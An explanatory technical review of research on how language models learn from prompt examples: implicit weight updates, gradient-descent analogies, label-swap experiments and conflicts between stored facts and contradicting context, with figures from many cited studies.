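U = (Wd)Aᵀ / |A|²

where Aᵀ is A written as a row and |A|² is its squared length. Multiplying U by A gives (Wd)(AᵀA)/|A|², and since AᵀA = |A|², this equals Wd. The only condition is that A isn't zero.

For example, let W = diag(2, 4), which doubles the first number in a vector and quadruples the second. Let A = (1, 0) and d = (0, 0.5).

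- With the examples and the original weights, the output is W(1, 0.5) = (2, 2).
- Without the examples, Wd = (0, 2) and |A|² = 1, so U has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The changed matrix W + U has the rows (2, 0) and (2, 4). Applied to (1, 0), it also gives (2, 2).

A full transformer block needs one more correction, because the residual stream also carries d past the MLP. Dherin and colleagues make this correction by changing a bias, a vector that the block adds to its output. Many current models have no such biases, so *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives equivalent changes to other parameters, layer by layer, for Gemma, Llama, Falcon and similar designs.

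A test of this identity on Gemma 3 1B used a prompt requesting a weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. One copy of the model received the prompt, while the other received neither the prompt nor any earlier output but had its weights recalculated for every token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two copies produced the same token every time. In a less precise number format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and a more stable version of the calculation restored full agreement. The identity therefore holds in a real language model, apart from rounding errors.

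### What the identity does not prove

The derivation does not depend on where d came from. Swapped labels, gibberish or random noise would each produce some d with a matching U. Dherin and colleagues note that their result applies to any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. Such a network has not learned to use examples, so the existence of U can't be evidence that a model learns from them.

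The update also depends on the query, because attention computes both A and d from the current text. Suppose another question after the same examples gives A = (0, 1) and d = (0.5, 0). Then Wd = (1, 0), and U has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which differs from the earlier matrix. Unlike fine-tuning, this update requires new weights for each generated token.

Even for a single query, many matrices give the right output. They include (Wd)wᵀ/(w·A) for any vector w whose dot product with A isn't zero. In the original example, w = (1, 1) produces a U with the rows (0, 0) and (2, 2), and W + U still turns (1, 0) into (2, 2). But it turns (0, 1) into (0, 6), where the earlier version gives (0, 4). Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest possible change, which is a sensible convention but not something the model ever computes.

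The smallest update has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. Other researchers have used rank-one changes to MLP weights to edit facts in a model, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that such edits use the mechanism that adapts the model to its prompt. But the resemblance may just follow from the algebra, since the smallest change that corrects the output for one input vector always has rank one.

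The gradient-descent formula of Dherin and colleagues also needs careful reading, because its loss is defined from the update itself. When the prompt grows by one token, U changes by some matrix G. They write this change as a gradient-descent step of size h on the loss −trace(GᵀW)/h. The gradient of that loss is −G/h, so the step adds exactly G. As they acknowledge, any sequence of additions can be rewritten this way. A fine-tuning loss instead measures how far the model's answers are from the labels in the examples. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the implicit update to explain many-shot jailbreaking, but they need a further first-order approximation to link that update to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

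To show that a prompt acts like training on its examples, researchers need evidence about how a trained model computes d.

### An attention layer that performs gradient descent

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, provide such evidence for a simplified transformer. Their main task is linear regression, in which the prompt contains pairs of numbers or vectors that follow a linear rule, and the rule changes from prompt to prompt.

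Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the rule is y = 2x, and the new input is x = 3. Ordinary gradient descent could start from a slope of 0 and take one step to reduce the squared error. With a learning rate of 0.2 and two examples, the new slope is

(0.2 / 2) × (2·1 + 4·2) = 1

The prediction for x = 3 moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

A linear attention layer, which omits the softmax, can produce the same number without calculating a slope. Each example's x is its key, its y is its value, and the new input is the query. The attention scores are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6. Weighting the values by these scores gives 2·3 + 4·6 = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3. The two methods agree in general because they multiply and add the same terms in a different order.

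This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer on random regression tasks and found that its predictions almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. They also blended the trained weights with the hand-built ones, and the blend performed just as well, which suggests that training had found the same method. Models with several layers improved on plain gradient descent by correcting for the curvature of the loss.

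Unlike the matrix identity, these results depend on the weights learned in training. In them, the attention layer behaves as if it fitted a small regression model to the examples, whereas the identity describes a change to the transformer's own MLP. Dherin and colleagues found a related pattern in a transformer trained on linear regression. Its implicit updates reduced the test error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions.

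Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, although they hypothesised that language models use similar mechanisms.

### Objections from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers have confused two claims. The first is that some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on ordinary text do so on any well-defined task. Regression experiments support the first claim. In those experiments, every training sequence was an in-context regression problem, whereas a language model's pretraining text does not consist of worked examples from the tasks that people later test.

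Shen and colleagues also compared the hand-built weights with those of Llama 7B, an early Meta model. At that model's size, the construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This difference is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems because, as Von Oswald and colleagues point out, only certain products of the matrices have to match it. Rotating the keys and queries together would fill in many of the zeros without changing any attention score.

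The order of the examples is a better test of whether prompting works like gradient descent. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference, but a prompted model can give different answers when the order changes. Shen and colleagues gave Llama 7B eight news classification examples in ten different orders and found that prompting and gradient descent differed in their sensitivity to order. A prompted model's sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent. Variants that update after each example also depend on order, and Shen and colleagues included these in their measurements.

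Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on three measures of performance. The agreement between the two methods varied with the dataset, the model and the number of examples, and the methods changed the model's output probabilities differently. The researchers concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

None of this contradicts the matrix identity. Shen and colleagues call an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning only if one set of updated weights reproduces the prompt's effect for every test input. Goldwaser and colleagues calculate new weights for each token, and they state that their result does not show that a transformer runs this learning algorithm. The regression experiments do establish that attention can perform gradient descent, and that training can produce this behaviour when it helps with the task. It is unknown whether a language model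 does anything similar with labelled film reviews. Function vectors offer another explanation, and so does the Bayesian account, which treats the examples as evidence about what the task is.

### Turning a prompt into a lasting edit

An exact update works for only one query, but a single update might be close enough for many. In the small example, the prompt adds (0, 2) to the output for the query (1, 0), and (1, 0) to the output for the query (0, 1). A matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) produces both additions. For the query (1, 1), that matrix adds (1, 2). If the prompt adds anything else for that query, no single matrix can match the prompt on all three.

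Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore look for the best compromise. They run a model on sample texts with and without an instruction, and record the vector aᵢ that each token produces without it and the difference dᵢ that the instruction makes. They then choose the matrix M that minimises the sum of |Maᵢ − Wdᵢ|². The solution is

M = (Σ Wdᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

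provided the inverse exists. For the part of the change that bypasses the MLP, the best fixed vector is the average of the dᵢ. This gives a justification for activation steering, in which researchers control a model by adding the average difference between its activations on contrasting prompts.

Mazzawi and colleagues tested the edits on an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B:

| Task | Accuracy with the original prompt | Accuracy with the edit instead |
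|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up an entry among 4 invented pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Look up an entry among 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

The edits also worked for rewriting toxic comments. About 6% of the rewritten comments were still toxic, roughly the same as with the instruction in the prompt, but they matched the meaning of the reference versions less closely.

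The result for capitals is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that the edits perform about as well as full prompts. Given the instruction, the model named 79% of the capitals, so its weights contained most of the answers, but the edit often failed to retrieve them. The invented pairs test new information more directly. The edit performed well on them, but accuracy fell considerably when the questions followed a different template from the ones Mazzawi and colleagues had used to calculate the edit. They attribute this drop to overfitting, in which the edit encoded the form of those questions as well as the dictionary.

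## Can examples in the prompt overturn the meaning of labels?

Function vectors and implicit weight updates describe how examples affect a model's output, but not how far examples can override its training. The film reviews with swapped labels test this for the meanings of words. Some models learn to call a glowing review "negative", but how reliably they do so depends on the model, its fine-tuning and the number of examples. Researchers also disagree about what should count as success.

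### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues used seven datasets. They covered film-review sentiment, financial sentiment, hate speech, subjective and objective sentences, duplicate questions, textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and types of question. The last has six labels, so they left it out of the swapping test. They tested five families of models:

- OpenAI's GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters
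- OpenAI's InstructGPT and Codex, whose sizes are not public
- Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters
- Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions of the three PaLM models

Each prompt had 16 examples per label, or 32 for a two-label task. The researchers gradually raised the share of swapped labels from 0% to 100%. The test items kept their true labels, so accuracy well below 50% indicates an override, while a model that is merely confused by the examples should score about 50%. A model that scores 80% with correct labels and learns the swap perfectly should score 20% with swapped ones.

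The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels in the prompt's examples to 22.5% with every label swapped. PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. Small models changed little and often stayed at or above 50%.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with scale. The largest GPT-3 model, davinci, fits this claim poorly, because it has 175 billion parameters but did not override the labels' meanings. Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which makes their claim partly circular.

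Skill at the task may explain some of the difference. A model that can't recognise duplicate questions will score about 50% whether or not the labels are swapped, so its score can't reveal an override. With correct labels, davinci did no better than chance on duplicate questions and entailment, while the largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored above 80% on both. The pattern did not hold for classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where swapping the labels lowered accuracy for every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues could not explain why.

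### Labels with no useful meaning

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with unrelated words, so that "negative" became "foo" and "positive" became "bar". The model's prior then favours neither answer, so it can choose correctly only by learning the mapping from the examples. Large models lost little accuracy, while small models lost much more. On entailment, PaLM's 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions scored close to chance, and only the 540-billion version did clearly better. Numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" for the largest Codex model.

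Comparing the two tests shows whether a model failed to learn a mapping or failed to overcome a prior. On film reviews, text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, followed the examples up to 74 percentage points more often when the labels were "foo" and "bar" than when the usual labels were swapped. It could evidently learn a two-label mapping from its prompt but couldn't apply one that contradicted the words' usual meanings.

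Small hints about the task can make a model rely on its prior again. When the template used "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", the smallest Codex model learned the unrelated labels less well, although the largest was mostly unaffected.

In another test, the examples were lists of 16 numbers, and the model had to work out which side of a hidden threshold a new list fell on. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. But among the PaLM models, larger size did not clearly help with this kind of task, so size was not the only factor here either.

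### Instruction tuning and symbol tuning

PaLM and Flan-PaLM differ only in their fine-tuning, so they give the cleanest evidence on what instruction tuning does. With every label swapped, no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance, whereas PaLM reached 31%. Yet with unrelated labels, the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the PaLM model of the same size by 9.6 points. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at learning from examples while making the ordinary meanings of labels harder to displace. (Conflicts over facts may behave differently.)

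This result doesn't necessarily apply to all instruction-tuned models, because the most striking override in the study came from text-davinci-002, which itself belongs to a fine-tuned family. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they couldn't tell whether fine-tuning was the only difference between the two models.

Several of the same researchers then tried to restore the lost ability through more fine-tuning. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) took 22 classification datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary words, numbers or strings of characters from a pool of about 30,000. Each training prompt contained 2 to 10 examples per label. Because there are no instructions and the labels don't reveal the task, the model can reduce its loss only by using the examples.

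The training is short. A thousand steps took about 16 minutes on 64 chips for the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, and the final models used between 1,000 and 4,000 steps. The researchers then tested them on 11 new datasets, with four examples per label:

| Model | Usual labels, before → after | Unrelated labels, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 61.6% → 54.3% | 44.2% → 52.8% |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 70.0% → 70.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% |
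| Flan-PaLM 540B | 77.4% → 78.8% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

These prompts contained no instructions, and guessing would score 42.4%.

The symbol-tuning study reversed the scoring for swapped labels by swapping the labels of the test items too, so a model that follows the examples scores high. Before symbol tuning, the Flan-PaLM models scored far below 50%. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5, 33.7 and 34.0 points, in order of size, which brought them level with the original PaLM models or slightly above, even though the tuning data included no swapped labels.

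On average, the symbol-tuned models were still not significantly better than guessing, although they did follow the swap on some datasets. A rise from far below 50% to about 50% could also mean that a model has lost the labels' usual meanings. This is plausible for the 8-billion-parameter model, which lost 7.3 points with the usual labels, but much less likely for the two larger models, which lost none. Symbol tuning therefore seems to have removed most of the damage from instruction tuning, but it did not produce models that reliably follow a swap.

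### Learning a mapping or recognising a task

A year before the swapping experiments, a simpler test suggested that models hardly use the labels in their examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, giving them 16 examples with randomly chosen labels. Random labels usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

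Other changes to the examples reduced performance more. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced it by 5 to 16 points when models predicted the label directly. Taking the example sentences from an unrelated source often reduced it by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues inferred that examples mostly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and how to lay out the answer. They argued that the models were not learning new tasks, if learning is strictly defined as picking up the relation between inputs and labels.

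*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls the two possibilities task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the examples help the model identify a mapping it already knows, which it could do from the inputs and labels without seeing how they are paired. In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the pairs.

The tests put these two processes in different positions:

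| Labels in the examples | What the prior favours | What the examples teach |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The right answer | No consistent rule |
| Swapped | The wrong answer, by the examples' rule | The reverse of the usual rule |
| Unrelated words | Neither label | A new rule |

Random labels are the weakest test of task learning because they contain nothing to learn. A model that finds no rule in its examples might sensibly keep using the one it already has, so its accuracy would not fall even if it were capable of learning a consistent rule. It should become less confident, but accuracy doesn't measure confidence.

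Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probability that models gave to the correct label. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models on nine datasets, with every number of examples from zero to the most that fit in the context window. Randomizing the examples' labels almost always lowered this probability on tasks that the models could do, and it did so on all nine datasets for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. On film reviews, that model's average log-likelihood for the correct label fell by 0.51, which in natural logarithms means that the probability typically fell by about 40%.

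Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed the effect partly because they measured accuracy and stopped at 16 examples. Random labels do more damage with more examples and in larger models. Min and colleagues did find one much larger loss, of nearly 14 points, for a 6-billion-parameter model on financial sentiment.

To rule out recognition, Kossen and colleagues built a task from private messages that two of them had exchanged. The models had to identify who wrote each message. Their training data may have included other authorship puzzles, but they can't have learned these two people's private writing styles from it. All but one of the models did better than guessing, so language models can learn at least some new mappings from a prompt.

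### How complete does an override have to be?

Kossen and colleagues also swapped the labels. The models followed the swap significantly more often than chance, and Kossen and colleagues say their results do not support Wei and colleagues' claim that small models ignore swapped labels. But the models remained less certain of swapped labels than of ordinary ones. This uncertainty levelled off as examples were added, and a gap remained when the context window was full. Telling the model that the labels had been swapped helped at first but made no difference later.

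Kossen and colleagues concluded that examples cannot fully overcome what pretraining taught. On large models, this conflicts less with the result of Wei and colleagues than it seems to, because whether a model has overridden its prior depends on the measure. A model that gives the swapped label a probability of 0.7 on every review has done so if the measure is which label is most probable, but not if the measure is whether the model becomes as sure of the new meaning as it was of the old one. Kossen and colleagues also call the effect of pretraining "permanent", which is too strong for the evidence, since a plateau within one context window doesn't show what would happen with a much longer prompt.

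The order of the examples also affects the result. When Kossen and colleagues switched between ordinary and swapped labels halfway through a prompt, in either order, the models ended up favouring whichever rule came second, even though each prompt contained equal numbers of both kinds of example. By their definition, an ideal learner would have treated the two prompts alike.

Task recognition and task learning may depend on different attention heads. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) predicts that, if so, disabling the task-learning heads should make a model more accurate on a prompt with swapped labels, measured against the true labels, because the model can no longer learn the reversed rule. Disabling the task-recognition heads should have the same effect as with ordinary labels. This would be a more direct test than comparing accuracy across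 prompts.

A model can also take little from its examples beyond the list of possible answers, as the small Omniglot models eventually did. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested this on six base models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether a description fitted a cat or a dog, and all eight examples were labelled "cat". Accuracy on dogs was 12% or lower in every model. For Qwen3-8B, it was 86% with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

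In another version, the labels were nonsense words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb". Four models gave these words a combined 42–67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu takes this as evidence that models retrieve answers from the displayed labels instead of inferring a task. But a person who saw eight descriptions labelled with nonsense words would probably not answer "dog" either. The result shows how strongly examples restrict the answers, and it is compatible with models learning a mapping from descriptions to those labels.

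### An override rate of exactly zero

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and reported that none could flip its labels. His main evidence is an override rate of exactly zero, but his definition of that rate guarantees this result. He also says the models' outputs are incoherent and match neither the true labels nor the examples. That can't be true of any single answer on a two-label task, because he discarded unrecognised answers and each remaining one must match either the true label or the examples.

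The paper's ordinary accuracy figures are more informative. With eight swapped examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave answers that agreed with the swapped labels 52.6% of the time on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, both film-review datasets. The remaining answers matched the true labels. We would expect a split this close to even in the middle of a transition, when the examples have cancelled the prior but not replaced it.

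Other models went further in one direction or the other. The last column of this table is 100% minus the accuracy in the column before it:

| Model, on SST-2 | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 8 correct examples | Accuracy, 8 swapped examples | Answers that follow the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
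| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6% | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

By the 50% criterion, the base Llama model overrode its prior with a quarter of the examples that Wei and colleagues used. It also scored 41.1% on IMDB. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's title that small models cannot flip their labels. They agree with the earlier finding on instruction tuning, since the model's tuned version followed the swap less often on both datasets.

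The study's setup also favored the prior more than Wei and colleagues' did. Every prompt began with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment, so the examples had to overcome an explicit request as well as the meanings of the label words. The study also stopped at eight examples, when accuracy was still falling and showed no sign of leveling off. The base Llama model scored 83.4% on SST-2 with two swapped examples, 66.4% with four and 37.4% with eight.

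A score below 50% isn't always a sign of an override, though. On one paraphrase dataset, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B scored 34.8% with eight examples with swapped labels, but only 42.9% with eight correctly labeled ones. The test works only for models that do well when the labels are correct.

### Newer models and longer prompts

The models in the 2023 experiments are long out of date, and follow-up work has mostly used small open models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) swapped labels on 16 datasets for models with about a billion parameters, including the transformers Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. They also tested Mamba models, which process text without attention, and hybrids of Mamba and transformers. All the models got better at giving the swapped labels as the number of examples increased, up to 32, and the transformers improved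 most.

This is good evidence that even very small models respond to a swap, which fits Kossen and colleagues' findings better than the original claim about size. It doesn't show that the models override their priors, because Wang and colleagues measured the gain over the same model with no examples. In an invented case, a model that gives the swapped label 15% of the time without examples and 40% with them has gained 25 points but still usually answers according to its prior.

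Longer prompts can test whether a plateau might just reflect a short context window. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) tried hundreds of examples in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. Liu cites their work as showing that many examples can overcome pretrained biases, while Krishna Kumar cites it as showing that smaller models struggle even with that many. Both descriptions could be true if weaker models need more examples.

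*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reuses their test, in which a model learns swapped sentiment labels for financial news. The model learned to give the swapped labels, but it needed substantially more examples than it did to adopt a persona from its prompt. A formula relating the number of examples to the probability of the new behaviour predicted the results with a correlation of 0.96 on data not used to fit it. This suggests that the meaning of a label is a strong prior that enough examples can outweigh, at least in the model tested.

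## What decides between a stored fact and a contradicting text?

A single sentence in the prompt can be enough to override a stored fact in a model's answer, which is not true of the meaning of a label. Researchers can predict fairly well when this will happen, and they can push the model towards the stored answer or the prompt's answer by altering a few attention heads. They have not found a part of the model that determines whether the answer follows the stored fact or the prompt.

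### Building a knowledge conflict

The experimenter first has to check that the model has stored the fact. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without help. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it consistently across several paraphrased prompts and rejected the alternative. They were this strict because language models tend to confirm whatever a question suggests.

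Unless a model is also tested without the contradicting text, a fact it never stored can be mistaken for one that the text overrode. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that some small models almost never named a book's real author when the prompt named a false one, but the same models couldn't name the real author without the false name either.

Next, the experimenter inserts the falsehood into the prompt. The simplest way is to swap one name, for example by writing that the capital of Poland is London before asking for the capital of Poland. The experimenter can instead argue for the false answer in a whole passage.

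Two ways of writing the contradicting text gave opposite impressions of how often models keep a stored answer. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) swapped names inside existing passages, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports both figures.

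Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence. If "Rome" replaces "Paris" in a passage that still mentions the Louvre and the Seine, those details point to Paris, whereas a newly written passage contains no such clues. The paper reports a 49-point gap, but it subtracts the rate at which models kept the old answer from the rate at which they adopted the new one. Models that kept the old answer 47% of the time adopted the new one at most 53% of the time, so the gap in adoption rates is at least 43 points.

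### Is it coherence?

Other studies have varied coherence directly, which Jeripity Venkata did not. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared the effects of a single false sentence and a coherent false passage on six kinds of fact, such as capitals, authors and company founders. Llama 3 8B gave the true answer 78.7% of the time with no contradiction, 11.0% after one false sentence and 0.4% after a coherent false passage. Fouilhé and colleagues used the same facts and found that a coherent passage of about 120 tokens produced more false answers than a single sentence in all 31 models they tested. The median increase was 19 points, but one model's increase was only 1 point.

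*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result. On one set of questions, Llama 3 70B chose the false answer 55.1% of the time after a single sentence but only 30.0% after a supporting paragraph. Qwen2.5 72B showed the same pattern. These were two-choice questions, so the trained answer appeared in the prompt as an option. That may explain the reversal, since Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept their own wrong answer more often if it appeared anywhere in the prompt.

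Coherent passages also differ from single sentences in length and repetition. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, Pythia 2.8B's rate of false answers rose from 29% to 93%. In models outside the Pythia family, the same filler often lowered the rate, by as much as 39 points. Stating the falsehood twice raised every Pythia model's rate to between 85% and 97%.

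A passage that elaborates on a claim usually repeats it, so some of the apparent effect of coherence may come from repetition. Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of passages of about the same length. One kind explained why the model's stored answer was wrong, and the other only repeated the contradicting text. On questions the model had to answer from the passage, repetition worked about as well as explanation, or better.

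### Familiar facts and plausible falsehoods

Jeripity Venkata tested five instruction-tuned models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Monthly Wikipedia page views served as a proxy for how often a model had met each subject in training. The falsehood was always one sentence, presented in one of several ways:

- The prompt contained only the false sentence and the question.
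- The model answered the question first. A second message then announced that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question.
- The prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. This condition used 100 questions.

The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence, first for the least-viewed third of subjects and then for the most-viewed third.

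| Model | Sentence alone | After the model has answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 95.3% → 71.7% | 11.8% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.0% → 94.5% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% | 76.5% → 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 84.6% → 53.8% | 55.9% → 27.3% |

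A false sentence on its own nearly always won, except against Llama on famous subjects. Once the models had given an answer, all but Gemini defended famous facts much better than obscure ones. (The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the rate for famous facts, but its own table gives it for obscure ones.)

The experiment can't separate the effect of having already answered from the effect of being warned about a conflict, because the second message included the words "New source disagrees". Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the model's earlier commitment and says that only the structure of the conversation differed. In a version that quoted the model's earlier answer without the warning, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

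It also kept questions that the models couldn't answer. Without any document, their accuracy ranged from 40% to 62%. The models may therefore follow false text about famous subjects less often partly because they are more likely to have stored the answer, not because they stored it more firmly. When the prompt quoted Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right.

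Other studies also find that familiarity matters, but not in every model. Fouilhé and colleagues asked models about capitals and found that how common the country's name is had a clear effect in 17 of 31 models, but none in Qwen3 32B, the largest they tested. Qwen3's developers report training on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, so Qwen3 may have learned even the rarest countries well. It's also possible that the general word counts used to estimate training frequency don't match Qwen3's private data.

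A fact can also be common but change over time, like the name of a prime minister. Jeripity Venkata measured this instability by counting edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found that the count predicted nothing beyond what page views already did. The measure is crude because it counts edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question. Earlier work on facts that do change over time found that instability was the better predictor.

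Larger models gave the trained answer more often in the Fouilhé study (rank correlation 0.53). This seems to contradict the finding by Wei and colleagues that larger models were better at overriding the meanings of labels. Part of the explanation is that larger models have stored more facts that a text can contradict, whereas even a small model has learned what "negative" means. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because the correlation was still 0.48 for capitals, which most models above a billion parameters had learned.

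Models are also less likely to accept an absurd falsehood than a plausible one. Wang and colleagues replaced true answers with either something of the same kind or something from a different category. Llama 3 70B chose the false answer 64.9% of the time when it was of the same kind and 20.2% of the time when it was from a different category. In the Jeripity Venkata study, one of Llama 4 Maverick's refusals involved a sentence naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

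### What the prompt asks for

Sun and colleagues varied the task while keeping the facts constant. They chose questions that published sources answer differently, so that a contradicting passage could be genuine, and had GPT-4o write implausible alternatives. One question was what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If the model's stored answer is a boulder, a plausible alternative is Mars's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party.

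In tests of GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, contradictions did little harm when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. When the models had to answer from the passage alone, all of them did worse if it contradicted their beliefs, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on implausible passages. When they had to ignore the passage, plausible contradictions lowered their scores more than implausible ones. On this task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its belief, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one.

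That last score looks hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which followed a false sentence at most 12% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. But both the models and the tests differ. Jeripity Venkata used one unsupported sentence and warned that it might be wrong, while Sun and colleagues used full passages, many from real sources, on questions where the model's belief was not clearly the better answer. In Jeripity Venkata's study, an explicit instruction had a larger effect than anything else. When told to use only the document, the same five models followed the false sentence at least 91% of the time, however famous the subject was.

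A conflict can also distort how one model grades another. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends applying motor oil to treat toothache at home. The question was whether home treatment is possible. The response being graded matched the reference answer, "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 responses, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

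Small changes of wording can matter as much as explicit instructions. When the prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the capital as a question, Qwen3 14B preferred the true one 0% of the time. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, the model preferred the true one 95% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues found swings of more than 65 points in all the newer model families they tested, so a model's rate of "context-following" means little without the exact prompt. They also found that stating that the capital is *not* London lowered the largest Pythia model's preference for London by 42 points but hardly changed the smallest model's, which suggests that the smallest model was copying the name largely regardless of the sentence's meaning.

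### Finding heads that favour one answer

A typical test prompt states that the capital of France is Rome, then asks for the capital. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) identified attention heads that promote either the stored answer or the one in the prompt. Jin and colleagues extended this work to trace where the conflict arises in the older models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

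The researchers first disabled the MLPs or the attention layers in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Disabling early MLPs changed the answer's probability greatly, but disabling late ones had little effect. At the last position, the middle and later attention layers mattered most. This suggests that early MLPs add information about France and Rome to the residual stream, and that attention later carries it to the last position, where the model answers.

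The researchers then stopped the last position from attending to particular words. That position received information about the question first. In later layers, when the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the same sentence made it less likely. The last position seems to get the stored capital from the country's name and the false one from the word "Rome".

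To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues used a technique called path patching:

1. Run the model on the conflicting prompt and record every head's output.
2. Replace "Rome" with a marker for an unknown word, run the model again and record the outputs.
3. Return to the original prompt and hold every head at its output from step 1, except for one head, which gets its output from step 2.

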